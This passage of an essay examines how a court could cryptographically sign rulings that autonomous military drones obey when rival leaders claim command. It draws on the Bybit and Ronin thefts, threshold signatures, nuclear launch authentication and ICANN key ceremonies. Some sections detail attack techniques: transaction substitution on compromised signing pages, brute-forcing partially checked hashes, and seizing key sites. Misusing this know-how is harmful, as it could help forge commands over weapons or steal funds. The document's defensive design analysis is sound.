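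The theft of more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows why. On Ethereum, one of the networks involved, the thieves wanted to give their own program control of a Binance wallet. This required a signed approval containing a number that matched the wallet's current transaction count, which kept changing. According to Protos' *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum*, the thieves submitted 50 signed approvals with different numbers, and the only valid one was enough.

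The drones could also go on hold until the court resolves the conflict. This avoids obeying the wrong person, but it gives a veto to anyone who can obtain a single contrary ruling. If Baker also commands a few thousand loyal human soldiers, he may benefit from having every drone in the country on hold.

A workable system would probably rank rulings by court first, then by sequence number within each court, and hold only when contradictory rulings have the same number. Units should also pass rulings to each other. Otherwise some drones might see only the ruling for Adams and others only the one for Baker, and neither group would detect the conflict and stop.

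### The Bybit theft

These rules all assume that the judges know what they are signing. On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit did not know what they were signing, and the company lost about $1.46 billion in what was then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

Bybit kept large reserves in a "cold wallet", an account whose signing keys stay on offline devices. Moving money out of it required three signatures. The signers reviewed each transfer on Safe{Wallet}, a website run by another company, and then approved it on hardware devices.

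The attackers began by taking over a Safe developer's computer on 4 February, according to Netlas' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack & How OSINT Led to Its Attribution*. From there they stole temporary login credentials for Safe's Amazon cloud account, which let them bypass its extra login checks, as The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that they worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid attention. On 19 February, at 15:29:25 UTC, they apparently replaced a file of Safe's website code with their own version, according to the forensic report quoted in Richardson's *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet* (2025).

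Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) found in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the new code left the website working normally for other customers. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer from the cold wallet, the code saved a copy of the real transaction, replaced it with a different one and sent that to the signer's device. After the signer approved it there, the code restored the original details and attached the new signature to them. The next signer therefore saw an ordinary transfer waiting for approval.

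Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last. In a later livestream that CertiK summarised, he said the web address was right and the transaction looked right, but he did not verify the details on his hardware device before signing. American Banker quoted him complaining that a transfer of this kind "doesn't exactly show the destination; it shows a lot of code".

The transaction he signed looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it made the wallet run a small program that replaced the wallet's controlling software with the attackers'. At 14:15 UTC the attackers tested their control by taking about $90, according to Crystal Intelligence's *The 10 Biggest Crypto Hacks in History* (2025). A minute later they took 401,347 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and large amounts of three related tokens. Zhou learned of the theft when his chief financial officer called him, half an hour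 after he had logged on to approve the transfer, according to The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025).

The attackers removed the malicious code from Safe's site two minutes after the attack, according to Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, but copies survived in the signers' web browsers. The security firm Sygnia found the code on all the computers used to start and sign the transaction, The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports. Bybit said that neither Sygnia nor a second firm, Verichains, had found any sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korean hackers. By August 2026, Bybit had recovered about $48.4 million and other firms had frozen a further $30.5 million, together about 5 percent of the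 loss, according to Bybit (2026).

Rivas and colleagues noticed that the signatures did not match the details the code restored. Safe's server could have detected the mismatch, and Safe appears to have added a check for it after the theft. The check would have made the attack harder but probably not impossible, because the attackers controlled the website's code and could also have changed what its pages displayed.

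Bybit could also have learned from the Indian exchange WazirX, which had lost about $235 million to thieves using the same method in July 2024.

### Judges at a clerk's computer

An attacker could use the same trick on a court that prepares its orders on a clerk's computer. The screen shows an order recognising Adams, but the signing devices receive one recognising Baker, which five honest judges unknowingly approve. Every drone then accepts the order because it passes all seven steps. As Check Point Research concluded from the Bybit case, requiring several signatures gives no security if an attacker can deceive the signers.

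The substituted order might also replace the judges' keys or the drones' trust anchor, which would be worse than naming Baker. Bybit's signers thought they were moving money and instead handed over control of the wallet. Rivas and colleagues fault Bybit for using a wallet that could do much more than the company needed, and Syed and colleagues would bar routine approvals from changing who controls an account. A court's order naming a commander should therefore have no field that can change the keys or the trust anchor.

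The most obvious remedy is to give signing devices their own screens. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains*, a 2025 work on blockchain security, calls for this so that users can compare the details on the device with those on the computer. Bybit's signers had hardware devices, but the information on them was nearly unreadable. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) traces this to wallet signatures, which engineers designed for computers to verify and which show people only fragments of what they are approving.

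A court could do better, because a short order such as "Supreme Court, ruling 42, commander Adams, all units" would fit on a small screen. The device would need its own copy of the vocabulary to turn the codes into words without relying on the clerk's computer. A hundred-page opinion would not fit, which is another reason to have machines act on the short order. The judges would still have to look at the screen before pressing the button, and Zhou's account suggests that busy people sometimes skip that step.

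The judges could also read the order's hash aloud before signing. If an attacker had tampered with one judge's computer, that judge's hash would differ from the others. But at Bybit the malicious code was on every machine, and in that case all five judges would read out the same wrong hash. So somebody has to compute the correct hash from the agreed text, on a computer that has never been connected to the clerk's.

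The judges would also have to read the whole hash. A typical modern hash has 64 characters, and people tend to compare only the first few and the last few. If the judges checked four at each end, Baker's staff would need a false order whose hash matched in those eight places. To find one, they could keep adding spaces to a false opinion, which would change its hash and therefore the order's. This would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can make in less than an hour.

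A second device from another supplier would help if one maker's product were faulty or compromised. In July 2026, thieves began emptying bitcoin accounts whose owners had used Coldcard signing devices. A software change in 2021 had left one model generating its secrets from only about a trillion possibilities, according to Crystal Intelligence. The thieves could run the same process on their own computers and guess the secrets "without ever touching the device" (Fortune, 2026). If all nine judges used one flawed model, Baker could forge their signatures. The court would need at least three suppliers, each equipping no more than four judges, to keep any single maker's flaw from exposing five keys.

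To check the text, a judge could use the second device only as a display and compare the two screens before signing. This would probably have exposed the switched transaction at Bybit if the second device had received it directly and described it in plain words. The check would help less if both makers used the same faulty display software, or if both devices took their text from the clerk's computer and the judge compared the screens only with each other.

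Unlike Bybit, a court can protect itself by publishing an order before it takes effect. If the order takes effect an hour after signing, the judges can go to another building, read the published order on an unrelated computer and, if it is wrong, sign ruling 43 to replace it. The bad order's signatures would remain valid, so the correction would have to reach every unit that had received the original. The delay would also leave Baker in command of the drones for another hour, and he could see from the published order which five judges had signed against him.

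## Who should hold the signing keys?

In the example so far, each judge has signed with a personal key. A court could instead give one key to its clerk, and a parliament could give one to its speaker. The court could also divide a key among several institutions or give it to custodians outside government. The choice determines whom Baker would have to capture to forge a ruling and whom he would have to silence to block one.

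| Arrangement | Who can sign alone | Who can block | After a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges hold a key each, and five must sign | Nobody | Any five judges | The other eight carry on |
| The clerk or speaker holds one key | That officer | That officer | Signing stops until a successor has the key |
| Three institutions hold three shares each, and five shares must sign | Nobody | Any two institutions | The institution names a new holder |
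| Nine outside custodians hold a share each, and five must sign | Nobody | Any five custodians | Somebody has to choose a replacement |

### Judges, clerks and custodians

Giving the key to the clerk is the easiest arrangement to run, because the clerk can sign whatever the court lawfully decides, even when judges are recused or seats are vacant. But the clerk can also sign a ruling the judges never made, or refuse to sign one they did. If Baker dismisses the clerk and appoints another, the drones will obey whichever of the two has the signing device. A spare key in a deputy's safe would let the court keep working if the clerk died, but it would also give thieves a second key to steal.

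With personal keys, the people who made a decision are the ones who sign it. One judge's death does little harm, but if vacancies leave only four judges, the court has too few keys to sign anything. A president who controls nominations could cause this by delaying them.

Recusals can leave a valid ruling without enough signatures. Suppose two judges step aside because they once worked for one party, and the other seven rule for that party by four votes to three. In many courts that ruling would be valid, but if only the majority signs, it has four signatures, and the drones obey only rulings with five. Lowering the threshold would make forgery easier. It would be better for a signature to certify only that the court reached this result, so that dissenting and recused judges could honestly sign. The drawback is that judges outside the majority could then hold up a ruling they dislike by refusing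 to sign.

A drone recognises a new judge only by a certificate, so whoever issues the certificates can decide a disputed appointment. If the justice ministry issues them, Baker can certify nine friends as judges. If the sitting judges issue them, they can shut out a colleague whom the legislature has lawfully confirmed. Requiring both the court and the legislature to sign each certificate would stop Baker from packing the court alone, but a quarrel between the two could leave a lawful judge without a certificate.

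A legislature of 300 could give every member a key and require 151 signatures. An attacker would struggle to capture that many people, but a majority of 155 to 145 would fall short if five of its members had mislaid their devices. Every election would also require a large batch of new certificates. A speaker's key avoids both problems but has the same weakness as a clerk's.

Shares could also go to, say, the supreme court, the legislature and the national audit office. With three shares each and a threshold of five, no institution could sign or block a ruling by itself. But any two could do both together, which means the legislators and the auditors could issue a ruling that the court never made. Requiring at least two judges to take part would prevent this. The other two institutions could still block the court together, so the judges would no longer have final authority on the law.

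Baker would find it harder to round up outside custodians, such as retired judges or foreign universities. The internet's root key already relies on volunteers from many countries. For an army, the difficulty is legitimacy, because five private individuals could name a commander-in-chief. The custodians would also have trouble telling from a distance whether the judges asking for their signatures were acting freely. They could more safely keep shares of a backup key, for use if the court lost its own.

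### Dividing a secret

The simplest way to split a key is to give each of two people half the digits, but then each already knows half the key. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, describes a better method that George Blakley and Adi Shamir found independently in 1979. The two-person version works because two points determine a straight line.

The court's toy signing key is 7, and any two of three judges should be able to recover it. The court picks a secret random step, say 3, and adds it to the key once for the first judge, twice for the second and three times for the third, which gives 10, 13 and 16. The sums wrap around as on a clock with hours numbered 0 to 10, so 13 becomes 2 and 16 becomes 5. The judges receive 10, 2 and 5.

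When the second and third judges meet, they see that their shares differ by 3, so the step must be 3. Going back two steps from the second judge's 2 gives minus 4, which is 7 on the clock face, so the key is 7. The first judge alone learns nothing about the key from the number 10, because the key could be 0 with a step of 10, 1 with a step of 9, and so on through every possible key.

A threshold of three uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and a threshold of five uses a more complicated curve. The method can also give some holders more weight. The textbook's example is an imagined British rule for the time after a prime minister's assassination, under which two ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm a weapon. Each minister gets a point on a line that leads to the code, and each general gets a point elsewhere on a flat surface containing that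 line. Two ministers' points determine the line. Three generals' points, or one minister's and two generals', determine the surface, which also leads to the code. A similar construction could make a judge's share count for more than an auditor's.

Succession needs as much care as the division of the key. The chapter warns against letting a deputy end up with both halves of the key when a commander dies. A court would face the same risk if a chief justice's share passed automatically to the next most senior judge, who already held one.

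### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir's method exposes the key during signing, because the holders must combine their shares on one machine. Whoever controls that machine can copy the key and sign without the holders from then on. Threshold signatures avoid this by letting each holder compute part of the signature separately.

In the toy scheme, the hash of "Obey Adams" was 19 and the signing key was 7. Suppose the key is split into two shares that add up to 7, with one holder keeping 2 and another keeping 5. The first holder raises 19 to the second power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The second does the same with the fifth power and gets 10. Anyone can then multiply 31 by 10 and divide by 33 to get a remainder of 13, which is the signature that the whole key produced. Neither holder has revealed a share. Working schemes combine this method with shares like Shamir's,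 so that any five of nine holders can sign. In some, the holders also create the key jointly, so that no machine ever contains the whole key.

The drone then checks only one signature against one public key. When a judge retires, the holders can issue a new set of shares for the same key, and the drones need no new certificate. The old shares still work together, though, so at least five of the nine old holders must destroy theirs.

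The combined signature doesn't show who signed, since any five of the nine judges produce the same signature, 13. If two contradictory rulings appear, separate signatures identify the judges whose keys signed both. Combined signatures leave all nine under suspicion, so a judge who secretly helped Baker could deny it.

Anonymity would offer the judges some protection, because Baker couldn't tell from the order which five to punish. But many courts publish how their judges voted, which would give him a good idea of who signed. A court could also collect personal signatures for a sealed archive before releasing the combined one, but Baker would then have a reason to seize the archive. Separate signatures seem better for a dispute over command, because the court may urgently need to find out which key has been compromised.

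### How many should have to sign?

Suppose there are nine holders, and Baker has a 10 percent chance of capturing each one, independently of the others. The chance that he captures five particular holders and misses the other four is about 0.00066 percent. There are 126 ways to choose five people from nine, so his chance of capturing exactly five is about 0.083 percent. His chance of capturing five or more is about 0.09 percent.

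The same arithmetic applies to holders who are ill, travelling or unable to find their devices. If each is unavailable 10 percent of the time, the results are:

| Signatures required, out of nine | Chance that Baker captures enough keys | Chance that too few holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 61% |

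Raising the threshold from five to seven makes forgery about 300 times less likely, but the court then fails to sign about one time in 19.

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design systems like these, had to void its own election because one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his share of the key for decrypting the result (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association had divided the key among three trustees and required all three shares, so that no two trustees could collude. It started a new election at once (heise online, *WTF*). Yung resigned, and future elections will need only two of the three shares (Slashdot, *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key*, 2025). If each trustee independently has a 10 percent chance of losing a share, the old rule would fail 27 percent of the time and the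 new one 2.8 percent, but the new rule allows two trustees to collude.

The table understates the risk of failure for a divided court, because it assumes that any five of the nine judges will sign, including dissenters. If only the majority signs, a five-to-four ruling needs all five majority judges to be available and fails 41 percent of the time, while a seven-to-two ruling fails 2.6 percent of the time. This is a good reason to have each signature certify the result and not the signer's agreement with it.

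### Holders who fall together

Real captures are rarely independent. If all nine judges work in one courthouse and a raid on it has a 10 percent chance of success, each judge still faces a 10 percent risk, but Baker now has a 10 percent chance of getting all nine keys, so a higher threshold gives no protection. If the judges work in three buildings, three in each, and each building independently has a 10 percent risk, he gets at least five keys 2.8 percent of the time, about 30 times as often as with nine separate locations.

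Thieves exploited this weakness in March 2022. Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity, required five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, controlled four. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) reports that the attackers took those four and a fifth that belonged to another organisation. They withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million digital dollars in two transactions. Ronin's *Back to Building* admits that the company had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals and took six days to notice. Sky Mavis then planned to expand to 100 key-holding computers, which would help only if they belonged to many different organisations.

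Honest people can also fail together. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly loaded six live nuclear warheads onto a plane and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Five separate checks should have caught the error. If each check had failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all five would have failed together once in 100,000 times. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that people slack off when they rely on others to check, and the airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal one. Nine judges would make the same mistake if each assumed that a colleague had read the order carefully.

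### The president's card

The American system for authorising nuclear weapons begins with a single key holder. According to the Congressional Research Service, only the president can order their use, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Knight-Boyle recounts in *All the King's Weapons* that a National Security Council paper established this rule in 1948 and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024.

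The US president proves his identity with a plastic card known as the "biscuit", which carries a random code that a National Security Agency machine reportedly generates every day. Officers in the Pentagon's command centre ask for the code and check that it matches, which takes a few seconds, according to Blair (2018) in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. They then send the launch crews a message of about 150 characters containing the war plan, the launch time, a code that must match one in the crews' safes, and another code that unlocks the weapons. Blair points out that the president has none of these launch codes, which only the Pentagon centre and its alternates hold.

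Lewis and Tertrais (2019) distinguish the authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to use them. The card a US president uses to authenticate a launch order concerns only authority, so a thief couldn't launch anything with the card alone.

This is fortunate, because presidents have been careless with the card. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes, and the FBI later recovered the card from a hospital bin. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. According to a less certain story, Jimmy Carter sent his to the dry cleaner in a suit pocket. If Clinton had needed a new card every morning, someone should have noticed the loss the next day, so the card may change less often than that.

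The Washington Times (2021) reported that rioters in the Capitol came within about 100 feet of Vice-President Mike Pence on 6 January 2021, which raised new questions about the security of the launch codes. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD Processes and Procedures to Alert DoD Officials* (2022) later examined what would happen if the president's emergency satchel went missing. It found the alert procedures sufficient and concluded that nobody could use compromised materials to launch a weapon. Nearly all the reasoning is redacted in the public version.

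The system sets a low threshold for the launch crews. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them all, so the other three crews could refuse without preventing a launch. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the general requirement as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never otherwise. The low threshold helps ensure that an ordered launch happens, and withholding the unlock code from the crews until the order arrives helps prevent an unauthorized one.

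None of these codes shows whether an order is lawful, which is what Hering wanted to know. A crew in an underground bunker can't tell why the order was given. Knight-Boyle concludes that preventing an unlawful launch depends on a few senior officers at the command centre and at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

Everyone who makes, carries or checks the card also works for the executive branch. If Adams and Baker both claimed the presidency, officials there would have to decide whose card to honour, and a matching code would only confirm their decision. A court should therefore keep both its key device and the people who verify it outside the claimants' control.

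The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed adding two officials to the procedure for ordering a nuclear first strike. The defence secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. This would separate proof of identity from proof of legality, as a signed ruling would, but the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them. A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would instead require Congress to approve a first strike. The command centre would then need a way to recognise that approval.

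Congress declared in its defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

### Gorbachev's briefcase

A president who can't reach the command centre can't prove anything to it. Mikhail Gorbachev lost contact with his from 18 August 1991, when senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow him while he was on holiday in Crimea. Three officers with his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for authorising a strike, were on duty in a guesthouse about 100 metres from his residence.

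*Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates the prosecutors' account of what followed. At 16:32 every line went dead except a radio telephone to a nearby exchange, which stopped answering after 17:00. Valentin Varennikov, a general in the plot, told the senior duty officer that this was as it should be and that Gorbachev knew about it. The next morning, a guard turned away the officer in charge of the briefcase team, who had not yet heard of the coup. By 14:00 the duty crew had left the residence with the briefcase, and that evening they flew to Moscow in the president's plane with the terminal's memory erased.

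The KGB, the Soviet secret police, controlled both Gorbachev's guards and his telephone lines, so it could isolate him and the officers who looked after his key at the same time. The plotters therefore didn't need to steal or break any code. Boris Yeltsin later broke up the KGB, and Vladimir Putin kept the president's guards and communications outside its main successor, under his own direct control. A court's key holders would also need guards and communications that didn't depend on either claimant.

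Witnesses disagreed about whether the Soviet forces needed Gorbachev's briefcase. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff division responsible for it, testified that losing the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. But the head of the Soviet military-industrial commission said the General Staff could retaliate without the president. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* reports that the chief prosecutor also considered the briefcase inessential. A CIA assessment of Russia, which the press reported in 1996, similarly found that political leaders probably could neither launch without the General Staff nor prevent it from launching, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Prospects for Unsanctioned Use of Russian Nuclear Weapons*.

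The judges' signatures may be as dispensable as Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase if the army keeps a second way to change the drones' commander, perhaps for maintenance or emergencies.

The other two briefcases belonged to the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Both supported the coup, so a rule requiring two of the three holders to agree would not have stopped the plotters. A threshold can fail as easily when keyholders share loyalties as when they share a building. A speaker's key would also have been a poor safeguard, since Anatoly Lukyanov, the chairman of the Soviet parliament, took part in the plotters' discussions, though he refused to join their committee.

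According to Tsypkin's sources, the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force doubted that the coup would succeed and agreed to keep the plotters from sending orders to the nuclear forces. Operators in Moscow switched off the two remaining briefcases. Tsypkin calls the system's weakness "political, not technical". What saved it could also be called political, and automated forces would have fewer people in a position to hesitate.

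### A veto over national defence

Knight-Boyle objects to proposals like Betts and Waxman's because they would in practice give unelected officials a veto over the president. Giving signing keys to judges could raise the same objection, since many judges are also unelected. An army that needed signatures from five judges before it could return fire would also be useless in a war.

Drones can follow their recognised commander's orders without consulting the court, which signs a ruling only when the commander changes. If the judges can't or won't sign, the existing commander stays in charge and can defend the country. The key holders could then veto a change of command but not individual military decisions.

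This is still a great deal of power. If Baker is the existing commander, five judges can keep him in command by refusing to sign. If a president dies, the drones may have no commander until the court meets, so the court or legislature should sign an order of succession in advance. Somebody would still have to certify the death, and the drones would have to recognise that certificate too.

The hourly statements described earlier could create a much broader veto. If drones go on hold after 72 hours without one, whoever runs the court's server can disarm them by switching it off. Several institutions could each run a server, and a statement from any one of them would keep the drones working. But each additional server would give a thief another chance to steal a key and conceal a new ruling.

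Some evidence from nuclear-armed states suggests that sharing decisions need not weaken a country's defence. Lewis and Tertrais studied all nine and found no sign that adversaries consider those with collective decision-making less credible. But they oppose giving the US Congress a role in launch decisions, and they would require the president to hear senior advisers without giving them a veto. Their finding therefore supports consultation within a government more than it supports giving keys to judges.

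A veto may also prevent a disaster. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to surface. Its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, he needed the agreement of all three senior officers on board, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

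### Judges as targets

Judges who are about to decide who commands an army are in danger whether or not they hold keys, because Baker gains if they never rule. If they do hold keys, he has another reason to go after them, since he may want five of them alive and within reach of their signing devices. Giving the keys to a clerk or outside custodians would shift this added danger to people who probably have fewer guards.

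Requiring more judges to sign makes a ruling harder to forge but easier to block. If seven of nine must sign, an attacker needs seven judges to forge a ruling but can block one by killing or hiding three. If five must sign, he needs five to forge a ruling and five to block one.

For a court of nine, the least bad arrangement is probably to give each judge a personal key, require five keys to sign a ruling, and keep no more than four judges in the same place while the dispute lasts. Attackers who raided one location would then capture too few keys to forge a ruling, and the remaining judges could still issue one if they were all willing to certify the result. The judges would have to hear the case by video, as many courts did during the Covid-19 pandemic, and they might not be able to tell whether someone off camera was threatening a colleague.

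## What does a key ceremony do, and what can it prove?

Before a drone can rely on the judges' personal keys, somebody has to make and certify them, and convince people who distrust each other that nobody copied or swapped one. The usual method is a key ceremony, a scripted and recorded session in front of witnesses. The best-documented ceremonies are for the internet's root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, holds them in public.

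When software looks up a name such as example.com, it can check a chain of signatures, ending at the root key, to make sure nobody has altered the answer. The signatures do not identify the legal entity behind the name, as ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) points out.

ICANN uses the root key only to approve other keys. A separate company, Verisign, holds those keys and uses them to sign the directory of top-level domains such as .com. Nobody who helps guard the root key may also help guard Verisign's keys.

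### An afternoon in Culpeper

ICANN held its most recent ceremony on 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia. Its other ceremony site is in El Segundo, California. The purpose was to sign the key that Verisign will use from January to March 2027, according to *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) from IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the ceremonies. The ceremony was scheduled to take four and a half hours, after check-in and lunch.

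IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out who does what. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness, both trained staff, must enter the ceremony room together. Beyond that room is a cage with two safes. One safe controller opens the equipment safe, which contains the signing device, a hardware security module. Another opens the credentials safe, which contains deposit boxes. Each box needs two keys, one from the administrator and one from a community representative, a volunteer from the internet's technical community with no ties to ICANN or Verisign.

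| Role | What the person controls | Needed for a signing |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Shared access to the rooms, and one key to every deposit box | 1 |
| Internal witness | Shared access to the rooms | 2 |
| Equipment safe controller | Combination of the safe with the signing device | 1 of 2 |
| Credentials safe controller | Combination of the safe with the deposit boxes | 1 of 2 |
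| Community representative | The other key to one deposit box | 3 of 7 |
| System administrator | Repairs to equipment | 1 |

The boxes contain the credentials that activate the signing device. Three representatives insert theirs one at a time, and three must stay while the device is active. Smartcards also need a PIN, which is 11223344 for all of them. This PIN is published in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), so the protection comes from the safes and the deposit boxes.

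Next, the participants check the file of public keys that Verisign has sent for signing, a check that Bybit's signers lacked. Staff have already confirmed the file's hash with Verisign through a separate channel. At the ceremony, either a Verisign representative whom the participants know reads the hash aloud, in person or over a loudspeaker phone, or the signing software checks that the file follows from Verisign's previous request. An attacker who had tampered with the ceremony's computer could not change a hash read out by Verisign, because it comes from outside the room.

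The device then signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day part of the quarter. Each signature is valid for 21 days. In November it apparently did this four times, so that the operators could continue the current replacement of the root key, pause it or reverse it. The time stamps on the signing logs run from 19:25 to 19:39 UTC, so the signing took a small part of the afternoon. At the end, participants seal the device and the credentials in signed, tamper-evident bags and lock them away.

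IANA has published the footage from three audit cameras, the script with notes made during the session, the logs of the computer and the signing device, and a copy of the computer's operating system. Publishing these materials took eight days after the February ceremony (Foley, 2026, *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 60 Materials*). An outside firm also audits the operation every year.

ICANN usually holds four ceremonies a year, alternating between the sites. Each site has its own seven representatives. Conference slides by Ondřej Filip list 14 people, six hours and a 54-page script for one ceremony in May 2022.

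If every signing device failed, a different group of volunteers would have to help recover the root key from its backups. Seven people, who serve both sites, each hold a share of the key that decrypts those backups, and five of them must take part in a recovery. They usually keep their shares in bank deposit boxes, and each must prove once a year that they still have theirs.

### When the script fails

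The procedure lists the failures that staff should expect, including faulty devices, software, credentials and safes. The administrator consults the internal witness before deciding what to do, and staff handle every exception as an incident. Packet Clearing House also holds key ceremonies, and its *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2017) tells any participant who notices an error to interrupt. The script includes exception sheets for recording departures from it.

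In February 2020, a faulty lock kept ICANN's staff out of a safe in El Segundo. A locksmith had to drill the safe open, and the ceremony took place four days late. In 2023, ICANN generated a new root key but later abandoned it because the signing devices had reached the end of their life, according to a timeline from NOG.fi, a network operators' group. ICANN made another key in 2024 for devices from a different manufacturer. A court that bought all its devices from one supplier could face the same problem.

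The coronavirus pandemic prevented the representatives from travelling. On 7 April 2020 IANA updated its emergency rules with a procedure for long interruptions, and on 23 April it held a ceremony that signed keys for three quarters instead of one. It did the same in February 2021, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, and so needed only two ceremonies a year. Staff had to store the extra signatures securely and give them to Verisign only as needed.

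IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) also covers a ceremony that representatives can't attend and staff can't postpone. If there is time, the representatives send their deposit-box keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging. Otherwise, staff film themselves drilling the boxes open.

This is sensible for the internet, because the arrangement makes it very hard for anyone to use the key secretly, and ICANN could replace the key after an open raid. But the quorum of three would do little to hinder soldiers. IANA's policy requires each site to store everything needed to activate the signing devices. If Baker seized a court's key site built on this model, he would have the device, the credentials and a published PIN, and would need only a drill. During a dispute over command, a forged ruling might do its damage within an hour, before the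 key could be replaced. The judges should therefore keep their devices with them, or at least protect them with secret PINs.

### What the recording can prove

A good recording can show that the participants followed the script and that nobody handled the signing device alone. When ICANN makes a new key, the administrator announces its hash to the witnesses, so anyone can later check that the published key is the one the device produced that day. A court would benefit most from the announced hash. If witnesses had heard the hash of its public key two years before the dispute, Baker would have trouble persuading people that a different key had always been the court's.

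The cameras in the ceremony room cover only that afternoon. ICANN relies on door logs, other cameras, numbered seals and auditors to show that nobody used the device at any other time.

The recording also can't prove that the device is trustworthy. A dishonest manufacturer could build one that picks its keys from a list the manufacturer has kept, and the ceremony would look the same. A ceremony wouldn't have revealed the flaw in the Coldcard devices either. ICANN's staff compare the serial numbers of the device and its bag with numbers that the manufacturer sends separately. This should reveal a device swapped in transit, but not one that was faulty or rigged when it left the factory.

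A court could test for this with dice. Each judge would roll a die a hundred times, out of sight of the cameras, and enter the results into two devices from different manufacturers. Both devices would compute a key from the rolls by the same published method. If the public keys matched, neither device had substituted a key from a list, unless the manufacturers had colluded. But both devices would hold the judge's secret, and either could leak it later. The court would have to destroy one of them in front of the witnesses, as ICANN does with its retired devices.

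Threats made beforehand are even harder to detect. ICANN calculates that if 5 percent of its trusted people are dishonest, its rules keep the chance of a large enough conspiracy below one in a million. With two people in each of the four staff roles that control access, and seven representatives, the chance is about one in three million, assuming they act independently. But threats also work on honest people. If Baker's men visited enough of the participants the night before, the footage would show them calmly following the script.

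BTW Media's *DNSSEC Key Rollover and the Governance of Irreversible Mistakes* points out that a mistaken script can also mislead all the representatives at once. ICANN publishes its scripts in advance, so outsiders have a chance to find errors.

A ceremony also cannot make an institution legitimate. If Baker packed the court with nine friends, footage of a flawless ceremony would prove only that the keys belonged to them.

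### Making the judges' keys

A court would need a full ceremony when it first adopted signed rulings and a smaller one for each new judge. If the court and the legislature both have to sign a judge's certificate, each needs its own root key and people to guard it.

At the ceremony, each judge would choose a device at random from a sealed batch, so that nobody could prepare a bad one for a particular judge. The device would generate the key and display the public key's hash. The judge would read the hash aloud, and the witnesses would compare it with the draft certificate before the court and the legislature signed it. The judge could then sign a harmless test order and have a drone in the room check it. A legislature could do the same for its speaker and deputies at its opening session, when members of every party are present anyway.

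The ceremony would still not show that the army's drones contained the right trust anchor. To check that, the witnesses would need to visit the factory or the bases, pick drones at random and send them two test orders, one with genuine signatures and one with false ones. Much of the internet's address-checking software offers a partial equivalent by reporting which root keys it trusts, as CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* describes. Drones could send similar reports, but Baker's engineers could alter the software so that the drones reported the old anchor while using a new one.

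### Signing a ruling the same night

ICANN's ceremonies are slow because it has time. Its policy requires it to be able to hold one at 30 days' notice. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), Verisign would still have signatures for at least 33 days if ICANN lost the root key, and staff would have 48 hours to produce an interim key. But if the supreme court decides for Adams at six in the evening, it may have to get its ruling to the drones before midnight.

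ICANN got through the pandemic by getting the next keys from Verisign early and signing them far in advance. A court doesn't know its rulings in advance. It could sign one ruling for each claimant, much as ICANN signed for several possible outcomes in November, but anyone who stole the signed rulings could then choose the commander-in-chief.

The court should therefore do the slow work in peacetime and have a much shorter script for the ruling. The judges would check the order's wording and its independently computed hash on their devices, then sign. A second person would stay with each judge to watch and record. With five judges, this might take half an hour if the text was ready and the devices worked.

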